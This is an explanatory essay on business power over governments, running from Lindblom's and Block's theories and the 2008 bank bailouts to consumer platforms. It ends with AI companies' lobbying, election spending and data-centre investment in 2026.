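# Instrumental and structural power of business, and AI companies' leverage over states

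## How business influences governments with and without lobbying

Governments in market economies depend on private firms for jobs, tax revenue and most of what their citizens buy. Firms depend on governments for law, roads, contracts and permission to operate. Political scientists who study business power ask what each side can get from the other, and how. They developed most of the theory in the 1970s and 1980s with manufacturers and currency traders in mind. It is now a starting point for thinking about the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI).

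Suppose an environment ministry drafts a rule that would require cement works to halve their emissions. The minister might withdraw it after a lobbyist from the cement makers' association presents cost estimates and reminds the minister who paid for the last campaign. The minister might also shelve it without hearing from the industry, because the largest works employs 900 people in a district the governing party barely holds and the minister guesses that the owner would respond to the rule by building the next kiln abroad.

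The lobbyist has used instrumental power: influence through means outside a firm's core business, such as lobbying, campaign money and personal access to officials. The drawer is the work of structural power, which comes from a firm's place in the economy, because the government needs what the firm can withhold. Here the owner can withhold investment. Disinvestment, in this literature, means investing less, or investing elsewhere, in response to a policy or just the expectation of one. (Later writers also separate automatic power, which works because officials anticipate a reaction, from strategic power, which somebody has to use deliberately.)

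Lobbying and a minister's private guess about how businesses would react can both result in no rule, so the two cases look the same from the outside. Lobbying leaves evidence such as meetings and donations, but the guess leaves no record, so a researcher who counts only meetings and donations will miss it entirely. Attributing every missing rule to structural power is no better, because that claim can never be proved wrong. Identifying structural power therefore depends largely on whether researchers can explain exactly how ministers form these guesses and when the guesses are well founded.

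### Why governments have to induce investment

Charles Lindblom, a political scientist at Yale, gave the best-known account in *Politics and Markets* (1977). He had helped found pluralism, the theory that public decisions result from bargaining among many competing interest groups, but he now argued that business was unlike the other groups. As Blokland recounts in *Politics is no Match for Business*, Lindblom reasoned that business people perform public functions. They largely determine jobs, prices, growth and living standards, and a government may lose office over high unemployment or inflation.

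Lindblom thought that managers have real choices even though consumers influence what sells. Consumers can refuse a product, but only after someone else has decided to make it. Managers still choose the technology, the site, the organisation of the work and their own pay, and they must base many investments on guesses about future demand that current prices can't confirm.

In a market system, a government cannot order a company to open a factory in a poor region the way it can order a civil servant to open an office there. It can offer tax breaks, subsidies, roads, trained workers or protection from imports. Lindblom called the standing that business gains in this way its "privileged position". He wrote that an official who grants it "does not have to be bribed, duped, or pressured to do so", but only has to understand the job.

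Blokland's example is the factory that Tesla, Elon Musk's electric-car company, built in Brandenburg, a German state of about two and a half million people. Tesla planned to start with 12,000 workers. State and federal ministers received Musk in person, and politicians in Mecklenburg-Vorpommern, which had failed to get the investment, argued over who was to blame. The site needed new zoning plans, access roads, a water supply in a dry region and a railway station two kilometres from the old one. Ministers supported the project but could not give the consent it needed from others. Environmental tests and appeals by civil society groups delayed the final permit, and the plant, due to start production in July 2021, opened in March 2022.

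The privileged position of business also makes ordinary lobbying easier, so structural and instrumental power are hard to separate in practice. Companies have money to spend on politics and a professional organisation already in place, while a citizens' group has to build one in its spare time. Executives also know the officials. A minister who has spent a year discussing a factory with its owner will take the owner's call about a tax bill, and Lindblom suspected that neither would notice that the conversation had moved from one subject to the other.

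Lindblom sharpened the argument in "The Market as Prison" (1982), writing that many reforms automatically bring on their own punishment in the form of unemployment or a sluggish economy. Farrelly (2007), in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*, illustrates this with a government that doubles the minimum wage overnight. Employers would cut jobs and investors would move their money, so parties avoid such a policy even where it appeals to voters. Employers need not intend this as a punishment. Each responds to higher costs, and the government takes the blame for the combined effect. Lindblom argues that the market holds back change without stopping it altogether. He also argues that a market system prevents a state from becoming fully democratic, although no democratic state has arisen without one.

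The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky compared Lindblom's argument to Catch-22, since business harms democracy when it gets its way and the economy suffers when it does not. The comparison is a little unfair, because Lindblom did not think that business always won. In 1977 he believed that governments had been slowly gaining authority over it for decades, though Blokland adds that deregulation and privatisation soon reversed the trend. But Wildavsky did identify a gap in Lindblom's account, which explains why officials generally defer to business but says much less about when they will defy it.

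Lindblom proposed that the state buy control over firms that sell to ordinary customers, much as it does with American defence contractors, which accept close government supervision in return for assured profits. McNaugher (1980), in *Business and Bureaucracy*, a critique written at the Rand Corporation, agreed that the contractors submit to control but doubted that profit was the whole reason. Many of them had no other customer, and some, after years of building to military specifications, could do little else. Smaller suppliers that could also sell to civilians were leaving the defence business, partly because of the Pentagon's paperwork, although research at Rand attributed most of the loss to falling orders after the Vietnam war. McNaugher concluded that firms that could sell elsewhere would demand high payment to give up their autonomy.

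A firm's outside option is what it still has if it refuses the government's terms. A cement company with a site ready abroad has a good one, while a contractor that sells only to the government has almost none and so depends on the state. The privileged position that Lindblom attributes to business as a whole therefore belongs to some firms much more than to others.

### How a reform can fail without a conspiracy

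The sociologist Fred Block reached a similar conclusion from the Marxist side and traced the steps further than Lindblom did. His 1977 essay, which Jacobin reprinted as *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule* with an epilogue he added in 2020, argued against two groups of fellow Marxists. Instrumentalists treated the state as a tool of capitalists. Their critics thought the state had "relative autonomy", meaning that it could act against particular capitalists, for instance by controlling prices, for the good of capitalism as a whole, but that the ruling class would rein it in if it went too far. Block argued that the ruling class could do this only if it understood its own long-term interest and acted on it together. If such a class existed, the state would have little autonomy, and the critics' view would be close to the instrumentalism they had rejected.

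Block replaced the assumption of a far-sighted ruling class with a division of labour between capitalists and state managers, his term for the politicians and officials who run the state and want to stay in power. Capitalists accumulate capital and know their immediate interests very well, but they generally have no idea what it takes to keep the social order going. State managers have to think about that order because their own positions depend on it.

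Block gives two reasons why state managers look after business, whatever they think of it. The state lives on taxes and borrowing, and both become harder when economic activity falls. Voters also turn against a government that presides over unemployment and shortages. Private owners make most of the investment decisions that determine economic activity, so their ability to invest too little gives them a veto over policy.

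Businesses exercise structural power through what Block calls business confidence, the sum of individual investors' judgments about a country's political and economic climate. Each investor asks whether taxes are likely to rise, whether the workforce is under control, and whether officials will interfere. Foreign bankers and currency traders ask the same questions. They don't need to coordinate or think about the future of capitalism. For example, a chemicals firm that is wary of a new finance minister may postpone building a plant out of concern for that plant alone.

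Block then describes a left-wing government that wins an election and tries to carry out major reforms. Investors expect inflation, so traders sell the currency before any law has passed. The government can reassure investors and give up much of its programme. If it presses on instead, wages and social spending rise, firms raise prices to protect their profits, exports become more expensive, and the balance of trade worsens. Money leaves the country and foreign lenders hold back, until speculation that the government could at first tolerate becomes a monetary crisis.

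To defend its programme, the government has to control prices, imports and the movement of money across the border. These controls frighten domestic firms that had carried on as usual, because the firms may lose their profit margins, their imported parts or their ability to move money out of a falling currency. Investment drops, unemployment rises, goods run short, and the government loses supporters. It could still take over the idle firms and put people back to work, but it promised its voters a gradual transition and has not prepared them for anything so drastic. It loses an election or its majority, or the army removes it, and investors regain confidence because its successor has restored order.

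The sequence does not require any capitalist to act politically, and governments would worry about a fall in investment even if nobody lobbied. Block therefore treats lobbying as a subsidiary mechanism, the "icing on the cake of class rule". He still gives it some weight, because donations, favours and the recruitment of business people into government make officials less likely to consider ideas hostile to business. But most lobbyists want a contract or a tax concession for their own firm, and these requests do not add up to a policy for business in general.

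The sequence is a composite of several twentieth-century governments, including Salvador Allende's in Chile (1970–73). Chile is weak evidence for the claim that conspiracies are unnecessary. The United States was working covertly against Allende while investors were losing confidence in him, so the outcome cannot show that the loss of investor confidence would have been enough on its own. Block's argument is better as an account of what could happen without a conspiracy than as a history of these governments.

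Structural power of this kind can also stop a reform that would have benefited business itself. Investors' judgment is crude, and those who take fright don't consider whether the reform would be good for them in twenty years. In 1851, for example, French business welcomed Louis Bonaparte's coup, which promised order but deprived the middle class of its own political rights.

### When the veto weakens

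If investors can prevent any large extension of the state, its growth in the twentieth century needs explaining. According to Block, most of that growth happened in three kinds of period.

In a major war, governments control the movement of capital across borders, so foreign investors' opinions matter less. Military orders keep factories busy even if private owners don't want to invest. An owner who disrupted production would also look unpatriotic, which is dangerous in wartime. In a deep depression, investment has already collapsed, so governments don't fear the threat to withhold it, and voters are demanding action. Much the same is true during reconstruction after a war.

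Block's main example is Franklin Roosevelt, who became American president in 1933. A new reforming president would normally appoint a treasury secretary whom the financial markets trusted, but Roosevelt was able to appoint Henry Morgenthau, a neighbour from Dutchess County, and take the country off the gold standard. Block writes in his epilogue that leaving gold would ordinarily have driven large amounts of capital abroad. In 1933, however, the owners had nowhere safer to put it. The depression had weakened their threat to stop investing at home, and conditions overseas had weakened their threat to move capital abroad. It is hard to say how much each helped Roosevelt. The difference matters for other countries, because a small state in a slump with healthy economies next door would have only the first advantage, and might not have it for long.

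These openings close as governments use them to revive the economy. Popular pressure eases, governments again have investment to lose, and investors recover their veto. State managers then bargain over which of their new powers to keep. They give up some to calm business and keep others, partly because they like having them. Block expects the reforms that last to be mostly those that help private investment. For instance, workers' demands for schooling may end up giving employers a better-trained workforce.

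### Taxes in force and taxes that investors expect

In Block's sequence, the trouble begins on election night, before the new government has changed anything. Block does not separate the damage caused by a policy from the damage caused by anticipating it. In *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988) examined the theory with a formal model and found that the two effects differ sharply.

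The theory is false in what they call a static sense, because once the right taxes and transfers are in place, private owners will keep investing under almost any division of consumption between themselves and wage earners. It may be true in a dynamic sense, because the same policies reduce investment after investors begin to anticipate them but before the government puts them into effect.

A made-up example shows how both can be true. An investment of 100 returns 110 a year later. The government taxes profits at 40% and lets firms deduct what they invest, and the firm has other profits from which to deduct this investment.

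| Situation | Cost to the investor | Return after tax | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 100 | 110 | +10% |
| 40% tax in force, investment deductible | 60 | 66 | +10% |
| 40% tax expected next year | 100 | 66 | −34% |

With the tax in force, the deduction saves the investor 40 at the start and the tax takes 44 at the end. In effect, the government puts in 40% of the money and takes 40% of the proceeds. The investor puts in the other 60 and gets back 66, which is still a 10% return. The return would be the same at a tax rate of 20% or 70%, because the tax reduces the investor's cost and proceeds by the same proportion. Owners still pay heavy tax on the profits they take out and spend, so the state can shift consumption from owners to workers without reducing the incentive to invest.

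In the last row, the tax takes effect after the investment is made. The investor spends the full 100 this year, with no tax to deduct it from, and pays 44 of the 110 in tax next year. Anyone who can wait will do so, because the deduction lowers the project's cost to 60 once the tax is in force. The rate does not have to be high to have this effect. At a 10% return, any expected tax above about 9% turns investing now into a loss.

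Economists studying taxation found the same difficulty. In 1978 the Meade Committee, a British inquiry into taxation, recommended a tax of roughly this type, levied on a firm's receipts minus its outlays, including investment. *Gradual Reforms of Capital Income Taxation* (Howitt and Sinn, 1989) showed that such a tax can distort decisions more than an ordinary income tax when investors foresee a tax change. The deduction for investment keeps the tax from distorting investment decisions while the rate is steady, but it gives investors a strong reason to time their spending around a rate change.

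A government could try to avoid the waiting period by taxing without warning, but this is difficult in a democracy because parties campaign on their tax plans and parliaments debate them for months. Even after the law passes, investors may hold back if they expect another increase. Suppose an investment of 100 returns 110 the next year. An investor who deducts the 100 at a 40% tax rate and expects to pay 50% on the return spends 60 to get back 55. The government therefore needs to promise believably that the rate will stay where it is, which may be hard for a government elected to redistribute income.

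The illustration so far has assumed that the investor cannot move money abroad. *Capital Taxation with Open Borders* (Wallerstein and Przeworski, 1995) examines taxes on capital when money can move freely between countries. It finds that free movement tightens the limits on these taxes only when investors expect them to rise. If rates are stable and the government uses the right kind of tax, it can, without reducing investment, collect substantial sums from profits that owners do not reinvest.

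On the same figures, if a foreign project also earns 10%, untaxed, owners gain nothing by moving their money abroad once the tax is in force. A firm that has made a profit of 100 can reinvest all of it at home, which leaves its owners 66 after tax next year. Or it can pay the profit out, give 40 to the government and send the remaining 60 abroad, where it also grows to 66. In the year before the tax begins, however, the owners can take out the whole 100 untaxed and have 110 abroad a year later, against 66 at home. An open border therefore gives them a much better option than waiting, just when the government is most exposed. Wallerstein and Przeworski concluded that the greater mobility of capital did not convincingly explain why most rich countries had cut their top tax rates since 1975.

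Their results concern taxes, but the cement rule works differently. A tax with a full deduction does not change the rate of return. A rule that makes every tonne of cement more expensive to produce can lower the return for as long as it is in force, unless the company passes the cost on to its customers or the government compensates it in some other way. A minister who fears that the rule will stop the next kiln from being built may therefore have better grounds than a finance minister who fears that a tax on profits will deter investment.

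Swank's *Politics and the Structural Dependence of the State in Democratic Capitalist Nations* examines whether governments in fact give way to business, using data from 16 affluent democracies between 1965 and 1984. Low business investment was associated with cuts in the tax burden on companies, and the cuts were larger during economic crises. This does not necessarily contradict Block's expectation that crises free governments from business opinion, because the years Swank studied include nothing like the 1930s. In an ordinary recession, governments still have plenty of investment to lose and may well try harder to keep it. The data do not show whether officials cut taxes on their own initiative or because companies asked them to. They also would not include a draft that a minister drops before any firm has reduced its spending.

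## The 2008 bank bailouts and the political strength of consumer platforms

Businesses often lose political fights. Governments have raised taxes on profits, banned products and made factories install filters despite protests from the firms that would pay for it. Lindblom and Block traced the power of business to its control of investment, but firms also control investment in the years when they lose. David Vogel, in *Political Science and the Study of Corporate Power* (1987), argued that the usual tools for studying interest groups were enough to explain how much power corporations have.

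Vogel thought Lindblom exaggerated how much investment decisions determine economic performance and underestimated politicians' ability to steer those decisions. He added that business people are not the only ones who need inducements, since nurses, for instance, also stay away if the pay is too low. *The new political science of corporate power* (1987), an essay Vogel published the same year, describes in more detail the interest-group view that the power of business rises and falls with public opinion, the state of the economy, the political skill of particular companies and the strength of their opponents.

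The comparison with nurses is only partly right, because nurses have to organise before their absence frightens a minister, whereas investors can do so through separate decisions. Vogel's point about defeats is harder to answer, because a theory of structural power has to explain when business will lose.

### Firms that could cross a state line

In *Business Power and Social Policy*, Hacker and Pierson (2002) replied that structural power is "a variable, not a constant". The threat to disinvest works only if policymakers believe it, and they believe it more readily when a firm can easily move, as a clothing workshop can and a copper mine can't. Even when the threat is believable, a government learns from it only that investors are unhappy, not which policy would satisfy them. Hacker and Pierson therefore expect structural power to keep proposals off the agenda, and lobbying to shape the details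 of those that get onto it.

They tested the idea on American social policy. Before the 1930s the individual states set most of this policy, and a firm could move from Ohio to Indiana far more easily than from the United States to another country. By 1929 only six states had passed old-age pension laws. These laws let each county decide whether to pay, and about 1,000 people nationwide received a pension. No state had unemployment or health insurance.

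Legislators did pass laws that employers wanted or could tolerate. Compensation for workplace accidents spread quickly after 1910 because it spared firms expensive and unpredictable lawsuits. Pensions for mothers of young children also spread, since they cost little and these women were not expected to have jobs. Minimum wages for women would have cost employers more. Fifteen states introduced them, but in the industrial Midwest and Northeast only Massachusetts did, and it relied on publicity to enforce its law.

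State and local governments were willing to spend on other things. Between 1902 and 1927, their spending on education and roads rose about ninefold, from $475 million to $4.3 billion, while spending on public welfare rose about fourfold, from $37 million to $157 million.

Reform faced other obstacles besides employers. Courts struck down some of the laws, and trade unions opposed some of the minimum-wage bills. But reformers spent years drafting model laws for many states to adopt together and trying to negotiate agreements between states. They would have had little reason to do this unless they feared that firms would favour states that stayed out.

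In 1935 the Social Security Act created national old-age insurance and a system of unemployment insurance. Marion Folsom, an Eastman Kodak executive who advised on the plans, estimated that only about 5% of employers supported anything like it. As Block argued, the collapse of investment had already weakened the employers' veto. Hacker and Pierson give more weight to the shift of policymaking from the states to Washington, since a firm could not escape a federal payroll tax by moving from Ohio to Indiana, as it could a state tax.

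The New Deal is a confounded test, because employers lost most of their Republican allies in Congress in the same elections, so their instrumental power fell as well. The earlier pattern is better evidence, since it comes from comparing different laws and states within one period. Both cases suggest that a firm's outside option depends partly on which government makes the rule. Farrell and Newman similarly argue in *Structuring Power* that firms' exit options in global markets result from political struggles, rather than following automatically from globalisation.

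### Nine American banks and HSBC

In the autumn of 2008, the American and British governments had to keep their largest banks from collapsing. Both wanted to put public capital into all the large banks, healthy or not, so that the banks could absorb more losses before failing. Including the healthy banks would make it harder for investors to identify the weak ones and give taxpayers a stake in the banks most likely to recover.

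The American government got its way and put $125 billion into the nine largest banks, including JP Morgan and Wells Fargo, which were healthy enough to do without it. In return it received warrants, which let it buy bank shares later at the low prices of the crisis. In Britain, HSBC refused to take part and the common plan failed. The government put $111 billion into two weaker banks, RBS and HBOS, and told other large banks to raise capital privately.

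Culpepper and Reinke (2014), in *Structural power and bank bailouts*, attribute the difference to where the banks earned their money. Culpepper reports in *The economic footprint of its banks helped the US* that HSBC did about 20% of its business in Britain, while JP Morgan earned more than 70% of its revenue in the United States and Wells Fargo earned all of it there. If a hostile regulator halved domestic profits, a bank that earned 20% of its profits at home would lose a tenth of its total, while one that earned 70% at home would lose more than a third. The American banks also had to expect years of inspections and decisions by the same regulators, so defying them was too risky even for a healthy bank.

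HSBC could refuse because it depended so little on Britain. Its strength came from its outside option, the income it would still have abroad, whereas Lindblom's account would point to the bank whose loss would most hurt the British economy. Governments did depend on their banks as a group. According to *Structural Power and Contemporary Politics*, an essay on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, countries with larger financial sectors had larger bailouts relative to their economies. The size of the sector helped determine how much a government had to spend, but the terms for a particular bank depended more on where else it could make money.

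American taxpayers did better than British taxpayers. Culpepper put the American gain six years later at $8–10 billion, roughly 6–8% of the money invested in the banks, and the British loss at about $14 billion on paper, or about 13%. HSBC's refusal can explain only part of the gap, because RBS and HBOS would probably have lost the government money anyway, and a stake in HSBC could at most have offset some of that loss.

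Most earlier writers treated structural power as automatic, because they were thinking of officials who drop a policy for fear of disinvestment. HSBC's refusal does not fit, since its managers had to make a decision and stick to it. It was not lobbying either, because what made the refusal effective was the bank's foreign income. Culpepper and Reinke therefore ask separately where influence comes from and whether somebody has to use it deliberately. The two distinctions make a two-by-two table, filled in here with examples from banking:

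| | Strategic | Automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | A bank's lobbyist asks the treasury to soften a rule | A treasury official who used to be a banker already sees the rule as bankers do |
| Structural | A bank refuses the government's terms because it can live on its income abroad | Officials drop a rule because they expect banks to lend less |

Governments can also use structural power strategically. American regulators controlled access to a market that JP Morgan and Wells Fargo could not do without, and they used that control to press both banks to take bailout money.

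Lobbying, the main rival explanation, does not account for why HSBC could stay out of the bailouts while healthy American banks could not. The American banks had better access to officials than HSBC had in London, and the treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, had previously run Goldman Sachs. Lobbying may still help to explain why the American terms were mild. None of the nine American chief executives lost his job, while the heads of the two bailed-out British banks lost theirs.

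The difference in price is harder to dismiss as an explanation. The American government charged the banks 5% a year at first, and the British government charged 12%, so HSBC may have refused partly because the capital was expensive. But a bank that can raise its own money has little reason to want the state as a shareholder, even at a lower price. American regulators also had to threaten the healthy banks, which suggests the terms were not a bargain for them.

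According to Culpepper, British officials understood why the healthy banks should be included and proposed a collective plan themselves, but they could not make HSBC accept it. If this account is right, a lack of expertise does not explain the plan's failure.

Culpepper and Reinke relied partly on interviews to find out how the two sides had understood their choices, which the balance sheets could not show. A weakness of such interviews is that a banker would rather say afterwards that the government forced the money on him than admit that his bank needed it. The figures for domestic and foreign business are more reliable, though they cover only a handful of banks.

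Barclays is hard to explain with the theory. It did a larger share of its business in Britain than HSBC did, but it also avoided state ownership by raising money from investors in the Gulf. HSBC's refusal may have made this easier, because the government could no longer say that every large bank was taking part.

Woll (2016) also compared national bank rescues and agreed that differences in lobbying could not explain them, but she argued that finance has the most structural power when it remains collectively inactive. Where the industry failed to organise its own contribution, the government had to carry the burden of stabilising the economy.

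### When a refusal to invest becomes a strike

Banks and companies can also withhold loans and investment to bargain with governments. In *Capital Strikes as a Corporate Political Strategy*, Young, Banerjee and Schwartz (2018) use "capital strike" to mean disinvestment that firms combine with demands for a change in policy. Jacobin's *When Capitalists Go on Strike* (2017) lists forms such as layoffs, refusing loans, and moving jobs or money abroad. The firms promise to relent once the government meets their demands.

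Young and colleagues argue that a fall in investment can become a strike even if businesses didn't intend it as one. In 2008 investment fell mostly because of the crash, but businesses could then offer to resume it in return for concessions. Once a government has been through this, the threat of a strike may be enough to win concessions. The threat can be as vague as a warning about low business confidence or a reminder that companies are "job creators".

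Young and colleagues use financial reform under President Barack Obama as their case. Voters were furious with the banks, and Obama's party controlled Congress for his first two years. Even so, several proposals, including limits on the size of banks and higher capital requirements, were left out of the 2010 law or later lost much of their force. The researchers attribute this more to the banks' control over credit and jobs than to campaign donations and lobbying.

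A capital strike is hard to distinguish from a recession. In 2009 a bank might have refused loans to put pressure on the White House, or because it doubted that borrowers would repay them. Stronger evidence of a strike would be firms naming their conditions and then investing again after the government met them, although their business prospects had not otherwise improved. Resistance in Congress or Obama's own caution could also explain the disappointing reform.

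A regulator that can punish one bank for refusing capital cannot easily make the whole industry lend. American banks may therefore have been weak individually in 2008 but much stronger as a group two years later. If so, the argument is consistent with the bailout comparison, in which the banks had to do what the government told them.

Researchers disagree about whether a deliberate strike is structural power. Fairfield (2016), in *Structural Power in Latin America*, reserves the term for investment decisions that the market coordinates, and counts political engagement by business as instrumental power. By that definition, a strike that firms organise to extract a concession is instrumental. Young and colleagues call it structural because firms are withholding something the government needs.

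The choice of definition affects what a researcher will look for. Fairfield's definition draws attention to organisation, which is difficult for strikers because a firm that stays out of a profitable project bears the loss alone and may prefer to let others strike. HSBC didn't need other banks to join it, because its own refusal was enough. The broader definition makes it easier to see why a trade association with a large budget and no factories can lobby but cannot strike. It also groups HSBC's refusal with a minister's private fear of disinvestment, since both depend on what the firm can withhold.

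In practice the two kinds of power reinforce each other, as Fairfield found in Chile. In 2014 President Michelle Bachelet proposed higher taxes on the rich to pay for education. Business owners warned that investment would dry up and unemployment would rise, and the government gave way on core parts of the bill. A student leader complained that the people issuing the warning were the ones who would stop investing. Business gives such warnings about almost every tax increase, and ministers don't always believe them. They are more likely to do so when the warnings come from people they know well, or from those with technical expertise and access to the media.

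Fairfield also shows that mass protest can weaken business. Student protests in 2011 and 2012 broke business's usual veto and put the tax reform on the agenda. There was no similar mobilisation while politicians negotiated the bill, and business won its concessions then.

### Companies that voters would miss

Large technology companies lobby too. Amazon spent about $13 million on lobbying in the United States in 2017, five times as much as five years earlier. But Culpepper and Thelen (2019), in *Are We All Amazon Primed?*, argue that the most distinctive influence of such companies comes from their users. A platform company connects people who want something with people who provide it, as Uber does with passengers and drivers. If enough people rely on it in their daily lives, politicians hesitate to pass a law that might take it away. Culpepper and Thelen call this platform power.

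The political strength of consumer platforms resembles structural power in that it comes from the companies' ordinary business and works largely through what politicians anticipate. But politicians who regulate Google or Facebook worry about angry voters more than about unemployment, and they are not afraid of losing investment. The two companies employ relatively few people, and nobody expects them to stop investing in their own platforms because of a new rule.

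Older monopolies rarely had this advantage. People depend on their electricity company but don't love it, and they want the state to stop it from overcharging. A platform such as Amazon is popular and, unlike a popular brand such as Lego, also hard to give up, so its customers often side with it against the regulator.

Culpepper and Thelen support this with surveys from 2018. In one international survey, 74% of people trusted technology companies to do what is right, more than trusted any other industry. In an American survey, 56% wanted technology companies to restrict false information online, even if that limited freedom of information, but only 39% wanted the government to do it. These answers show that the companies were popular, but not how many people would change their vote over a regulation, which is what a politician needs to know.

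Some platforms have made it easy for their users to complain to governments. When American cities threatened to regulate Uber, it often added a button to its app that sent a protest to the city government. Amazon similarly funded a campaign in California for a referendum against a law that made online retailers collect sales tax. It dropped the campaign after legislators agreed to delay the law by a year. Amazon's slogan was "More Jobs Not Taxes", so it was relying on fears about investment as well as on its popularity.

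A platform's users give it little political help if they vote elsewhere. Uber's passengers mostly live in the city whose council regulates it, while Airbnb's guests are visitors. When hotel unions, tenants and affordable housing campaigners in New York united against Airbnb, the company could not call on enough local voters to resist them. In Europe, Airbnb took its case against city restrictions to the European Union (EU), where it could claim to speak for travellers from every member country. Airbnb did better with a jurisdiction large enough to include its customers, whereas a firm in Ohio gained from having many small ones to choose from.

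Platform power also weakens when people think about an issue as citizens instead of as consumers. In Denmark, taxi companies and unions accused Uber drivers of evading tax. The largest union paid for comic videos about a man who praises Uber until his colleagues and his mother-in-law point out what it does to the welfare state. The videos had 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people. The debate in Denmark became about paying one's share of tax, while in American cities Uber had largely kept it on cheap rides and the taxi monopoly.

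In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, revealed that American and British agencies were collecting data from the servers of companies including Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Apple. The European Parliament was already working on the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. Companies had lobbied hard over the draft, but the public had paid little attention. Newspaper coverage rose sharply after Snowden's revelations. The companies now appeared to be siding with the intelligence agencies, and public anger helped the Parliament make the law considerably stronger.

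The timing supports the explanation, although work on the law had begun before Snowden's disclosures. Users could also easily support the law because it promised them more privacy without threatening to close any of the services. A law shutting down Google's search engine would have been a much harder test of their loyalty.

Culpepper and Thelen doubt that public anger can restrain platforms for long, because consumers forget. They expect more from courts and competition authorities, which do not have to face voters. In 2015 Facebook spent $45 million in India promoting Free Basics, a free but limited internet service, and urged its users to write to the telecoms regulator in support. The regulator complained that Facebook was turning a consultation into an "orchestrated opinion poll" and ruled against the service in February 2016.

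## AI companies and their governments in the United States and Europe

American AI companies lobby much as other large firms do, and in 2026 they began spending much more on it. In the first half of the year, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, nearly doubled its federal lobbying spending to $2.22 million, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, roughly tripled its spending to $3.53 million, according to a Financial Times report that Al Bayan published in Arabic (2026). Between July and September, the two companies and the chipmaker Nvidia spent another $7.5 million, nearly 60% more than a year earlier, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. That brought the three companies' total for the year so far to about $18 million, somewhat more than Amazon spent in 2017.

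### Election money on both sides

The companies and their backers put far more into elections. According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), AI developers, executives and investors gave over $180 million to industry-affiliated political groups ahead of the November 2026 midterms.

The donors wanted different things and financed two rival networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its biggest donors, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First wants stronger safeguards, and much of its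 support comes from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) adds that Anthropic gave its millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that the money not be spent on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million himself.

The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress who had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's law regulating AI. In the June Democratic primary, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Despite the greater spending on his behalf, he finished second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Bores's loss removed a candidate the opponents of regulation disliked, but the winner did not clearly agree with them.

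*A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reported before the vote that Bores had warned the attacks would deter other legislators from regulating AI. If he was right, the money could also influence legislators it wasn't spent on. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes the same effect in the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PACs owe much of their leverage in Congress to lawmakers' fear of them. This is instrumental power, but it works automatically once lawmakers are afraid.

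By November there was less to fear from AI money in elections. Sledge found that, as of late October, only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that AI and cryptocurrency groups together backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races that had a result by 4 November, though most of that money came from cryptocurrency. The Democrats won control of Congress, so some of the Republicans would probably have lost whatever the AI companies did. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly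 not working.

The companies have done better in Congress. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the Financial Times that the industry had failed to get Congress to stop the states from regulating AI. But little else had changed in legislation, and she thought the companies had had a good quarter. Members of Congress had introduced at least 99 bills on AI, about half of them to reduce harms. Most bills die in any Congress, however, so the failure of these bills is weak evidence of lobbying. The companies were also asking for different things, since they disagreed about safeguards, openly released models and federal oversight.

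### Investment that a government would miss

Lindblom and Block would have paid more attention to what the companies plan to build than to their donations. Anthropic alone has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026), a reading of the prospectus for the company's planned stock market listing. Commitments on that scale give other companies a reason to build data centres and power plants, and all of those companies would have to reconsider their plans if Anthropic cut back.

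The American economy's dependence on this spending is harder to measure. Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American growth in the first half of 2025. That category includes much besides AI, and the calculation does not deduct imports, which economists subtract when calculating gross domestic product. If a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $6 billion on imported chips and servers, investment rises by $10 billion but domestic production by only $4 billion. Without AI investment, some of the money, workers and electricity would also have gone to other projects. The economy would therefore lose less than the 92% figure suggests if AI investment stopped, although a president would still not want it to stop shortly before an election.

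The Trump administration at first favoured light federal rules. David Sacks, then its chief adviser on AI, warned that a patchwork of state laws could stifle innovation. A warning like this may come from fear of losing investment, fear of losing to China, or conversations with the companies. The policy would be the same in each case, so the cause can't be identified from the policy alone, as with the cement ministry's missing rule.

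Voters near the building sites were less worried about losing the investment. They rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November, and the Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building one in their area. Lindblom assumed that voters would punish a government for missing out on a large investment, as politicians in Mecklenburg-Vorpommern feared after Tesla went elsewhere. But a finished data centre employs few people, and its neighbours live with its demand for power and water. The economic growth from data centres shows up in national statistics, so a president may lose more from a cancelled project than the county that would have hosted it.

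### Before and after a data centre is built

A company has the most leverage over a host government while it can still build somewhere else. Raymond Vernon, an economist who studied multinational companies, argued in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) that bargains between companies and host governments tend to shift in the government's favor after the company invests. Political scientists call this the obsolescing bargain. For example, a mining company can demand low taxes before it digs, but it cannot move the mine if the government later raises them.

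Suppose a data centre costs $5 billion to build and should earn $1 billion a year, after running costs, for eight years. If the county announces before construction that it will charge $600 million a year, the company expects to keep only $3.2 billion over the eight years, less than the building cost, and builds elsewhere. If the county introduces the charge once the centre is running, the company has already spent the $5 billion, and it pays because it would still keep $400 million a year, whereas closing would leave it with nothing.

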